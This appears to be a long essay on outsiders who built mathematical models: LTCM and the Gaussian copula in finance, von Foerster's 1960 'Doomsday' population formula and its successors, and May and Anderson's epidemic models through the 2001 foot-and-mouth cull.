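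Traders kept using the formula after the smile appeared. They now quote option prices as implied volatilities, with a different volatility for each strike, although the formula allows only one.

### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, founded the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1994. His partners included Merton, Scholes and David Mullins, an economist who had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Many of the other partners were traders from Salomon with graduate training in finance or economics. The fund relied on mathematics, but the people running it came mainly from finance and economics rather than physics.

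The fund looked for pairs of nearly identical investments with different prices. A newly issued 30-year U.S. government bond, for example, usually costs slightly more than one issued a few months earlier, because it is easier to sell. The fund would buy the older bond, sell the newer one short, and wait for the prices to converge. The gains were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply them. After fees, its investors earned about 20 percent in 1994, 43 percent in 1995, 41 percent in 1996 and 17 percent in 1997.

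At the start of 1998, according to Roger Lowenstein's history *When Genius Failed* (2000), Long-Term Capital Management had $4.7 billion of its own capital and had borrowed about $125 billion. A 1 percent fall in its assets would therefore have wiped out more than a quarter of its capital. On August 17 Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and price differences that the fund expected to shrink grew instead. The fund's models put a typical daily gain or loss at about $45 million, but on August 21 it lost $553 million. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen banks and brokerages, which put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund. The fund had lost about $4.6 billion that year.

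The fund's trades in different countries had looked unrelated in past data. MacKenzie's separate 2003 study of the fund explains why they failed together. Other banks and funds had imitated the fund and held many of the same positions. When some of them had to sell, prices moved against everyone who held those positions, which forced more selling. The partners knew that crises could widen price differences and had arranged long-term loans to survive them, but they underestimated how much their own success had drawn others into the same trades.

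### The Gaussian copula

Banks in the 2000s made a different mistake about simultaneous losses. They pooled loans and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the others are wiped out, so its value depends mainly on whether many loans default at once.

In 2000 David Li, who had trained in statistics and actuarial science, proposed a convenient way to calculate this. Actuaries already used functions called copulas to describe linked lifetimes, such as those of a husband and wife, where one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated a loan's default like a death and linked the loans with the Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal curve.

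In the simplest version that banks used, every loan has a hidden score, a random number drawn from a normal distribution. Part of the score is shared by all loans and represents the state of the economy, and the rest is random and specific to each loan. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which is set to match the loan's probability of default. One number, the correlation, determines how much of the score is shared.

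Suppose each loan in a large pool has a 5 percent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 30 percent of the loans default. This happens about once in 7,000 cases if the correlation is 0.1, and about once in 70 if it is 0.3. The average number of defaults is the same either way, so data on individual loans cannot show which correlation is right. Analysts had to estimate it from a few mostly calm years.

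In 2007 and 2008, house prices fell across the United States and mortgages defaulted together. Standard & Poor's had estimated that tranched securities of this kind that it rated AAA had a 0.12 percent chance of defaulting within five years. About 28 percent defaulted, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Part of the error came from the copula itself. Under it, the more extreme a bad event is, the less likely one loan is to suffer it when another does, at any correlation below 1.

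Reflexivity made things worse. High ratings attracted investors, so lenders could sell their loans quickly, and they lent to people who were less likely to repay. The default rates in older data no longer applied to the new loans.

Many specialists knew the model's weaknesses. Li told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that very few people understood its essence. MacKenzie and Taylor Spears later interviewed people who had worked with it in banks and found that many had disliked it before the crisis. Banks kept it partly because everyone used it, which let traders agree on prices and banks calculate their profits. As with options, different tranches of the same pool implied different correlations, so market prices were already inconsistent with the model.

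### Lucas, Goodhart and Derman

Economists had described this general problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. Central banks had found a stable relation between the money supply and interest rates, but when they tried to steer the economy by it, banks and customers changed how they held money and the relation failed. Ratings are a simple case. Once banks could earn more from a pool of loans with a high rating, they had a reason to design pools that just met the rating agency's formula.

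Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government allows 5 percent inflation in order to lower unemployment, firms and workers who learn to expect it will build it into prices and wages, and unemployment may return to where it was. The old data came from people who did not expect the new policy, so economists cannot use those data to predict how people will behave under it. Lucas concluded that models should describe people's aims and constraints, which a policy does not change, and derive behavior from them.

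His remedy has limits. LTCM's partners and the inventors of portfolio insurance understood optimizing investors very well. In both cases, the trouble was that so many other investors were following the same strategy and had to sell at the same time, which nobody could have learned by studying an individual investor's aims.

Emanuel Derman, who worked in particle physics and at Bell Labs before joining Goldman Sachs in 1985, came to a similar view. At Goldman he became one of the best-known quants, the mathematically trained employees who build pricing, risk or trading models for banks and funds. *My Life as a Quant* (2004) contrasts physics, where the laws rarely change, with finance, which depends on people's passing opinions of what things are worth. A physical theory can describe the world directly, but he thinks a financial model is closer to an analogy that helps people work out the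 price of something unfamiliar from the prices of familiar things.

His own work shows how such a model is used. In 1994 he and his colleague Iraj Kani replaced the formula's constant volatility with one that varies with the share price and the date, chosen so that the model reproduced the whole smile. The model could then price less common options consistently with those already trading. But a model that can match any smile does not explain why the smile exists, and quants have to recalibrate it as market prices change. After the 2008 crisis, Derman and the mathematician Paul Wilmott wrote an oath for modelers, which includes the line "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations."

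### Renaissance Technologies and what profit shows

The best trading record belongs to outsiders to finance. Jim Simons was a prize-winning geometer and a government codebreaker before he founded the firm that became Renaissance Technologies. He mostly hired mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, and avoided people with Wall Street experience. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Renaissance's Medallion fund earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after fees from 1988 to 2018.

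LTCM's early profits are weaker evidence of skill than they look. Suppose a strategy earns 2 percent a month but has a 1 percent chance each month of losing everything. About 62 percent of the funds that follow it will survive four years, earning about 27 percent a year. Nobody could tell from those records alone that the strategy would eventually ruin the funds.

Medallion's record is harder to explain in this way, because it is much longer and the fund makes enormous numbers of short-term trades. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who came to Renaissance from speech recognition research at IBM, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time. If bets are independent and win or lose the same amount, a firm that is right that often has about a 7 percent chance of an overall loss after 10,000 bets, but only about a one in a million chance after 100,000. Real trades are not fully independent,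 but three decades of profit are still a long out-of-sample test.

The test shows that the patterns existed and that Renaissance could trade on them profitably after costs, but not that anyone knew what caused them. Zuckerman reports that by 1997 the firm's researchers could not fully explain more than half of the signals they were finding. The firm tested its signals statistically and kept some that had no obvious economic explanation.

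This kind of knowledge is also narrow. Renaissance limited Medallion's size because larger trades would move prices against it, and eventually closed the fund to outside investors. Its funds for the public held shares for longer. In 2020 the main public stock fund lost about a fifth of its value, while Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent. Renaissance has never published its methods, so specialists cannot adopt them or check why they work.

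## The 1960 forecast of infinite population and its failure

Renaissance can test a trading signal on thousands of trades, but a formula for the world's population gets a single test, which takes decades. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, presented the best-known such formula. It showed the population approaching infinity on that day if humanity went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

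The authors, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, worked in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He had recently published on the growth of cell populations but was not a demographer.

### The mathematics of hyperbolic growth

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his coauthors argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger and disease, so its growth rate should rise with its size. If N is the population and a₀ and k are constants, then

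dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Integrating this shows that N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line over time. At some date t₀ it reaches zero, and N becomes infinite:

N = C/(t₀ − t)^k

where C = (k/a₀)^k. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

The case where k is 1 is easiest to follow, because the growth rate is then proportional to the population. With the article's value for C, 179 billion, a population of one billion grows by 0.56 percent a year, two billion by 1.1 percent and four billion by 2.2 percent. The first doubling, from one billion to two, takes about 89 years, the next takes 45 and the one after that 22. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 179 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, and the population is finite at every date.

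Von Foerster and his coauthors fitted the formula to 24 published estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ. They found a k of 0.990 ± 0.009, a C of (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and a t₀ of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7 percent. The .87 in t₀ corresponds to mid-November, but the uncertainty of more than five years made it impossible to calculate the day. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), von Foerster picked the day himself, and 13 November was his birthday.

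The article claimed that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It added that its own extrapolation went only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is true in time, since 68 years is a small part of two millennia, but in those years the curve rises from 2.7 billion people to infinity, so nearly all of its growth lies outside the data. The article also reported that the formula, run backward, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It presented this as a joke, but the result also shows the danger of using the formula outside its range.

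### The curve and the actual population

The formula gives these figures, next to rounded estimates of the actual population:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the curve requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

World population stayed ahead of the formula's forecast for three decades, although many readers had thought the formula absurd. The debate continued in *Science*. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 item titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993.

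Whether the specialists did better than the curve depends on which projection one picks. In 1951 the United Nations projected between 3.0 and 3.6 billion people for 1980. The curve gives 4.0 billion, and the actual number was about 4.4 billion, because death rates in poor countries had fallen much faster than demographers expected. But in 1958, two years before the Doomsday article, the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was about 3 percent too high, while the curve was about 13 percent too high.

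The growth rate of the world's population departed from the curve long before the total did. It peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and then fell, while the curve required it to keep rising. Moffett (1994), in *Population Question Revisited*, explained that the total kept climbing because poor countries had so many young people who were about to become parents. He put the population at 5.6 billion, exactly on the curve, so a comparison of totals alone would have made the forecast look excellent. But he also wrote that the population would double by 2035 at current rates, which implies growth of about 1.7 percent a year, when the curve required 3.0 percent. In 2010 the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model.

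### The demographic transition

The Princeton demographer Ansley Coale was among those who replied to the article in *Science* in 1961. According to Kosmo, the demographers' main objection was that the time a population takes to double cannot shrink without limit, since a pregnancy alone lasts about nine months.

The limit matters much earlier than the nine months suggest. In the early 1960s, about 35 babies were born each year for every 1,000 people. If that rate had continued and nobody had ever died, the population would have grown by 3.5 percent a year. A demographer could have calculated in 1960 that the curve requires faster growth than that from about 1999 onward.

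The problem is not visible in the formula, which combines births and deaths in a single growth rate. Population growth had accelerated mostly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Suppose women have six children each and four die before adulthood. The two survivors replace their parents, and the population stays level. If medicine, hygiene and better food then save three of the four, five survive, and each generation is two and a half times as large as the last. But once nearly all children survive, few deaths remain to prevent, and growth can no longer accelerate this way.

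Parents also have fewer children when they expect them to live, and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) credits contraception and the move to cities as well. Schooling makes children more expensive and delays marriage. Births eventually fall to about the level of deaths, and rapid growth ends. Demographers call the whole sequence the demographic transition. They had been describing it since 1929, and in 1958 Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover published projections for India that differed mainly in whether and when births would begin to fall. Specialists knew that the timing mattered, but they did not know how soon births would fall in poor countries.

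The Doomsday article treated lower birth rates as something society would have to impose. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on population like a thermostat, which would halve the birth rate and hold families to just over two children, and it mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. The world's birth rate is now less than half of what it was in 1960. Some governments used coercion, most notably China's, but birth rates also fell in countries that used none. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told the Austrian press agency that people seem to have had the peoplo-stat built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children (*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Tiroler Tageszeitung).

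### Forecast, warning or joke

Two weeks after the article appeared, Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) stated the date as fact in its headline. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not take the date literally and was using his equation to get attention.

The historian Alan MacEachern searched von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois for evidence of whether the article was a joke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria. An early version of the article had humanity "choke" to death on the forecast day, and the published version has a funnier line, that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". He never publicly admitted to joking, and he alone wrote the replies to critics that appeared under all three names. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then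 had to revise it in a hurry after learning that the letter was a joke.

MacEachern also found an urgent letter from a woman in Nova Scotia who was unwillingly pregnant in middle age. She argued that if women could choose how many children to have, the population problem would soon solve itself. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept the letters until he died. MacEachern thinks von Foerster may have been counting on that outcome, but does not claim to have settled the matter.

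The date was a joke and the alarm was probably sincere, but neither shows how much confidence the authors had in the curve. Their subtitle makes a conditional claim, that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. By Ballantyne's standard, an outsider can legitimately publish this. But the authors also made forecasts based on the fit. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations.

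Some people used the result as evidence. According to *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics, a chemical industry witness defended pesticides to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 by citing the coming population explosion, and the equation came up in a 1971 abortion case before the U.S. Supreme Court.

### Johansen and Sornette's singularity of 2052

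Physicists kept returning to the idea. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, argued that population growth depends on the square of the population, which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to world population, world output and six stock indexes. They concluded that the data were compatible with a singularity (a date when the formula breaks down) in 2052 ± 10 years for both population and markets.

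The predicted date depended heavily on the formula. A simple power law fitted to population gave 2078. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, giving the formula seven adjustable parameters. The best fit gave 2056, and another gave 2079. They also fitted eight versions of the population data, made by adding or removing a few points, and all but the one that stopped in 1970 gave broadly consistent results.

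For the Dow Jones index they used an even more flexible formula and threw out most of the fits because the parameters fell outside ranges they had chosen beforehand. The best remaining fit predicted a Dow of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they said to take the extrapolation near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, so the first forecast was only slightly early. At the end of 2025 it was below 50,000.

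Johansen and Sornette also offered a mechanism, taken partly from economics. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, people live at subsistence level, so the population grows as fast as technology allows. More people have more ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. These assumptions give von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Johansen and Sornette showed that knowledge and capital can also produce a singularity together when neither would alone. If new knowledge depends on existing knowledge to the power θ and on capital to the power β, this requires θ + β to be greater than 1. Later authors have reused such equations for economic output and AI. Kremer, however, also considered what happens when incomes rise and people have fewer children.

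Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They explained this as the rounding that physicists see near real critical points, where friction and finite size prevent anything from becoming infinite. The slowdown had begun 80 years before their predicted singularity, a gap they described as only 4 percent of the period they studied. This explanation makes the theory very hard to refute, since faster growth supports it and slower growth can be read as the start of the transition.

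Specialists had a simpler forecast at the time. Four years earlier, Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) had reported a study by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues, which found that the world's population might reach 10.6 billion in the next 80 years but would probably never double again. The United Nations now expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

### Yakovenko's peak and the Vienna conference

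In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the original curve using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, the date when the population would become infinite. The points fall close to such a line from about 1700 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, whose singularity would come in 3130. Von Foerster's two-thousand-year law therefore mostly described three centuries of growth, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels.

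After 2000 the points bend away from the line. To describe this, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics that turns the singularity into a smooth peak:

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

Here t₀ is 2030, C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. The population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. Yakovenko justifies the cutoff by arguing that growth cannot keep accelerating once the time scale of change is as short as a human life. But because the formula is symmetrical, the population must fall as fast as it rose, regardless of how many children people choose to have. In 2062 it would be shrinking by about 1.6 percent a year, roughly twice the rate at which deaths exceed births in Japan today.

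Yakovenko's forecast already looks too low. Kosmo estimates a population of 8.3 billion for 13 November 2026, which is above Yakovenko's maximum, and the population is still rising. Yakovenko uses World Bank counts, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, so the miss is small so far. He argues that a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings, and the United Nations has moved its expected peak closer in recent years. The seminars listed in his *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* were mostly for physicists and mathematicians, with one in economics and none in a demography department.

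Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, revisited the Doomsday article in *Science* in 2026. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he considers von Foerster's mathematics valid and says the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. As a parody, he applied Japan's current rate of natural decrease to the whole planet and calculated when it would be empty. He extends his criticism to current fears of depopulation and to AI, where rapid progress may be real without leading to endlessly accelerating growth. Ediev views the formula more favorably and thinks it may have captured a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge and knowledge helps more people survive.

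On 12 and 13 November 2026, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna held a "Doomsday Conference", where researchers discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that speakers mentioned acid rain and the ozone layer, two problems on which warnings led countries to cut pollution. The case that the Doomsday article helped is weaker, because although birth rates fell, as its authors had urged, they fell mostly among couples who had probably never heard of it.

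## A physicist and a zoologist rebuild epidemic modeling, 1973–2001

Von Foerster and his coauthors, none of them a demographer, forecast the world's population. Robert May, another physicist who turned to studying populations, worked on disease with the zoologist Roy Anderson. May and Anderson's methods are now standard in epidemiology.

May wrote his doctoral thesis on superconductivity at the University of Sydney, and the first entry in his *Full bibliography* is a 1959 paper on a charged two-dimensional gas. He turned to ecology around 1970, when many ecologists thought that a community with many species and many links between them was more stable than a simple one. May imagined a community in which chance decides which species affect each other and how strongly. Using physicists' results on random tables of numbers, he showed that a large community of this kind becomes unstable when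 its links exceed a sharp limit in strength, and that adding links lowers the limit. If each species has links to ten others, the community recovers from small disturbances only while the typical link is weaker than about 0.32 of the strength with which a species limits its own numbers. With forty links per species, the limit falls to 0.16.

May set out the argument in *Stability and Complexity in Model Ecosystems* in 1973, the year he became a professor of zoology at Princeton. He acknowledged that real food webs are not random, and concluded that complex communities must survive because of the particular pattern of their links. Ecologists have looked for such patterns ever since.

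### The partnership with Anderson

Anderson had a doctorate from Imperial College London on the parasitic worms of the bream, a freshwater fish. Most epidemic models, including Kermack and McKendrick's simple one, kept the host population fixed. In two papers in *Nature* in 1979, Anderson and May let the hosts breed and die, so that a disease could keep the host population down. British researchers between the world wars had kept adding healthy mice to infected colonies, and the model matched the sizes at which those colonies settled.

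Some of the mathematics was older. In *The transmission dynamics of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)* (1988), May and Anderson trace R0 back to Ross and Macdonald. Their main contribution was to connect the equations to facts that doctors had been recording for decades, such as the age at which people catch a disease. Their 1991 book, *Infectious Diseases of Humans*, became the field's standard text.

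Rubella, for example, is mild in children but can severely damage a fetus. Suppose R0 is 12 and people live for about 70 years. Without a vaccine, people catch rubella at about age 6 on average, and about 3.4 percent of them catch it in their twenties. If doctors vaccinate half of all infants, the virus circulates less, so the other half catch it later, at about 14 on average. The share of the whole population who catch it in their twenties rises to about 6.1 percent. A partial vaccination program can therefore harm more babies than no program at all. Specialists had also seen this, since the epidemiologist George Knox published a similar analysis in 1980. Greece later tested it unintentionally. Fewer than half of Greek children received the vaccine in the 1980s, and in 1993 doctors confirmed 25 babies with congenital rubella, an unusually large outbreak.

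Other physicists followed May. Neil Ferguson wrote his 1994 Oxford thesis on the physics of random surfaces. *The model crisis*, a history of British disease modeling, recounts how he then joined Anderson's group, which was modeling mad cow disease. Christophe Fraser wrote his 1997 thesis on magnetic monopoles in particle theory and switched to epidemiology a year later. Michael Tildesley, who later modeled foot-and-mouth disease, had a doctorate in the fluid dynamics of stars and planets. Not all the modelers came from physics. Bryan Grenfell began by working on whales and krill, and Angela McLean wrote her thesis on measles under Anderson. The physicists mostly joined groups that already included biologists and stayed for decades, so they were outsiders only at the start.

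### Why the average number of partners misleads

AIDS was a harder problem than rubella because doctors had known of it for only a few years. By March 1988 the United States had about 55,000 reported cases, but most people with the virus had no symptoms, and many did not know they had it. May and Anderson wrote its reproduction number as

R0 = βcD

where β is the chance that an infected person infects a given partner, c is the rate of acquiring new partners, and D is how long an infected person stays infectious, perhaps eight years for HIV.

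They counted partners rather than sexual acts partly because of a study of 80 married people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Ten of the 55 wives of infected men had the virus, as did two of the 25 husbands of infected women. The number of acts made no visible difference. One wife had caught HIV after a single act, while 11 remained uninfected after more than 200.

The obvious value for c is the average number of new partners a year, but this is too low when people differ. If m is the mean and σ² is the variance, which measures how much people differ, the right value is

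c = m + σ²/m

If everyone takes two new partners a year, the variance is 0 and c is 2. If instead 18 of every 19 people take one new partner a year and the nineteenth takes 20, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 18, so c is 2 + 18/2, or 11. The nineteenth person accounts for 20 of the group's 38 new partners a year, so someone who catches the virus is more likely to be that person than one of the other 18. That person then has 20 new partners a year to infect.

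If β is 0.1 and D is eight years, R0 is 1.6 in the first population and 8.8 in the second. Infections would initially double about every nine years in the first population and every eight or nine months in the second.

Early cases among gay men in rich countries doubled every six to twelve months. May and Anderson calculated that this required βc to be about 1, which agreed with a β of 0.1 and surveys showing an average of about ten partners a year. But the number of partners varied so much among the men surveyed that the standard deviation was larger than the mean. By the variance formula, c was then above 20, and with the same β infections should have doubled in under five months.

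The formula is still useful for deciding whom to reach first. If the nineteenth person cuts back from 20 partners a year to ten, c falls from 11 to 4.2. If the other 18 people halve their rate instead, c rises to about 14, because the most active person now accounts for a larger share of the partnerships. In 1996 the economist Michael Kremer, whose population model Johansen and Sornette borrowed from, warned that people with few partners might cut back more in response to AIDS than the most active people, leaving a riskier pool of partners.

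Specialists adopted the approach. *Modelling the public health impact of male circumcision for HIV prevention* describes the Anderson–May model as one of the first and most widely used for HIV, and *Estimation of the HIV Basic Reproduction Number in Rural South West Uganda* applies the variance formula to data from 1991 to 2008. Physicists later met the same formula when they studied epidemics on networks. The formula's main weakness is its assumption that people choose partners at random, in proportion to how active each person is. Very active people may mostly choose each other, or a wife's only partner may have many others.

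### AIDS and the population of Africa

Differences in how active people are also make an epidemic smaller for a given R0. The virus spreads quickly through the most active people, then slows down because the rest pass it on much less. A modeler who sees the fast early growth and assumes everyone is equally active will therefore predict far too many infections.

The simplest model in the 1988 paper treats everyone alike. If a population would grow by 3 percent a year without AIDS, and AIDS kills an eighth of infected people each year, growth stops when 24 percent of the population is infected, because an eighth of 24 is 3. Reported cases in Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In the model, an infection that starts by doubling every year eventually reaches about 94 percent of people, and the population collapses.

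May and Anderson warned that there was very little data on sexual partners in central Africa, and they moved on to models with age groups and differences in behavior. Using these models, Anderson's group still concluded in 1991 that AIDS could turn population growth negative in a few to many decades. Newspaper reports of the forecast were less cautious. In 1992 *The New York Times* reported Anderson's projection that the populations of the worst-hit countries would begin to shrink within 20 years. Anderson told *The Independent* that growth would fall from about 3 percent to zero within two decades in parts of Africa where 30 percent of people had HIV.

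Demographers disagreed with Anderson's projections. In *Models of the Demographic Effect of AIDS*, Stoto (1993) reviewed the models for the U.S. National Research Council and found Anderson's group "generally alone in predicting negative rates". Most of the others expected growth to slow but continue. Stoto also describes an unnamed State Department official who, after hearing the projections, suggested that Africa no longer needed investment in family planning. Two Rockefeller Foundation officials replied that Anderson had assumed no change in sexual behavior, and that women in badly affected areas still needed family planning.

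The specialists' own forecasts differed widely. In 1989 the United Nations and the World Health Organization gave six modeling teams the same starting data for an imaginary African country and asked them to project its state after 25 years. Under the middle scenario, the teams' estimates of the share of people infected ranged from 2.8 to 39.5 percent, and their estimates of population growth from 0.5 to 2.8 percent a year. Four of the six teams found zero or negative growth in the worst case, but that case assumed a 10 percent chance of infection in each sexual act, which is roughly the chance over a whole partnership.

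In 2002, when close to one in ten adults in sub-Saharan Africa was thought to have HIV, France's national demographic institute (INED) could still publish a paper titled *Will AIDS lead to a population decline in sub-Saharan Africa?* The region's population did not decline. Uganda, one of the countries that had worried people most, grew from 16.7 million people in its 1991 census to 34.6 million in 2014. Growth nearly stopped in Lesotho between the censuses of 1996 and 2006, but many people also left to work in South Africa. But AIDS killed more than a million people a year in the region at its worst, and life expectancy fell steeply in several southern countries.

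Anderson was right about the scale of the disaster and wrong about population growth. The specialists were right about growth, but many of them overestimated infections too. One projection by a U.S. interagency group, which Stoto treats as fairly typical, put the number of infected Africans at more than 70 million after 25 years. The actual number in 2015 was about 26 million. Anderson had told The Independent that he had seen no data proving that the spread had slowed anywhere, but later studies showed that new infections in Uganda had already peaked. Later projections by the U.S. Census Bureau, described in an IMF publication, assumed that nobody would receive antiretroviral drugs, but millions of Africans soon did.

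### Perelson, Ho and the virus inside a patient

A model of HIV inside one patient worked better, partly because it could be tested within days. Alan Perelson, who had trained in biophysics and worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, collaborated with David Ho's clinical group in New York. The amount of virus in an infected person's blood often stays about the same for years, and many doctors had concluded from this that the virus was mostly inactive. But a steady level could also mean that the body makes and destroys virus very quickly, just as a bath stays level when water runs in as fast as it drains out.

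Ho's group gave five patients a new drug that stopped infected cells from making working virus, and took many blood samples over the next week. Because the drug reduced virus production, the rate at which virus levels fell showed how fast the body was clearing the virus. In 1996 Perelson, Ho and their colleagues reported in *Science* that half the virus particles in the blood disappear about every six hours, and half the infected cells die in about 1.6 days. A patient with 100,000 particles per milliliter in 15 liters of body fluid has 1.5 billion of them, and must make more than 4 billion a day to keep the level steady. The five patients made an average of about 10 billion a day.

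This fast turnover explained why single drugs kept failing. HIV's genome has about 10,000 letters, and the virus makes about one error for every 30,000 letters it copies. With billions of new particles a day, every possible one-letter change is likely to arise daily, including those that defeat a drug. A virus that resists three drugs at once is much less likely to exist before treatment. Clinical trials in the same period showed that three-drug combinations could control HIV for years. George Shaw's group in Alabama, working with Martin Nowak, who was then at Oxford, had independently found similarly fast turnover in 1995.

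Unlike population modelers, Perelson had colleagues who could interrupt the process in a few patients and measure what happened. Their data could distinguish between two explanations that fitted the steady level equally well.

### The foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001

The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain was a much harsher test, because modelers advised the government while the disease was spreading. Thrusfield, in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*, writes that it began on a pig farm, probably with illegally imported meat, and had spread widely through sheep markets before anyone noticed. The government banned livestock movements three days after the first confirmed case. Its traditional remedy was to slaughter, within about a day, infected herds and other animals that had been in contact with them. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, calls the ministry's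 early efforts sluggish and says this helped bring in the modelers.

David King, who had succeeded May as the government's chief scientific adviser the previous year, drew on several modeling groups. At Imperial College, Ferguson, Anderson and the statistician Christl Donnelly wrote equations for the numbers of infected farms and of neighboring pairs of farms. Matt Keeling, Grenfell and others simulated every farm in the country. In their model, a farm's risk of infection depended on its cattle and sheep and fell with distance from infected farms. Veterinary epidemiologists led by Roger Morris, in New Zealand, had a third model.

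The Imperial and Keeling groups favored killing animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on all neighboring farms within 48 hours, whether or not the neighbors showed signs of disease. This policy, known as the contiguous cull, began in late March. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports that by the end of the epidemic, 2,026 farms had been infected and officials had culled animals on another 8,570 as a precaution.

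Counts of the animals killed differ in what they include. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a comparison with COVID-19, gives 4.2 million killed to control the disease. Others were culled for their welfare because the movement ban had left them without food or space, and Kahn gives a total of nearly six million. The veterinarians estimate about ten million, which seems to include young animals that official counts left out.

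Suppose that one in six neighbors of an infected farm would catch the disease, close to the 17 percent that King cited to Parliament. Officials then have to cull six farms to prevent one infection. If each infected farm infects 0.9 others on average, one infection leads to a chain of ten infected farms (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so the cull saves farms. If each infects only 0.5 others, the chain has two farms, and the cull destroys more farms than it saves. The case for the cull therefore depends on how well the older measures were already working.

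Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argue in *Destructive tension* that those measures had already controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. New reports peaked at the end of March, about when the cull started, but farmers and vets usually notice the disease several days after an animal catches it, so infections must have peaked earlier.

### The veterinarians' critique and the modelers' defense

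Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, criticized a culling policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models" and accused the modelers of scientific opportunism. They also complained about how the models treated differences between species. An infected pig breathes out far more virus than a cow or a sheep, and sheep often have such mild signs that farmers miss them. A farm next to infected pigs therefore faces a very different risk from one next to a few infected sheep. The models made only rough allowance for this, and the first Imperial model made very little.

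The other complaint was that the models used distance, along with records of earlier infections, to estimate how the disease spread between farms. But people and vehicles can carry the virus, and a road or a river can separate two farms that look close on a map. When investigators could not find how a farm had caught the disease, they often recorded "local spread" from a nearby case, which could make neighboring farms look more dangerous than they were.

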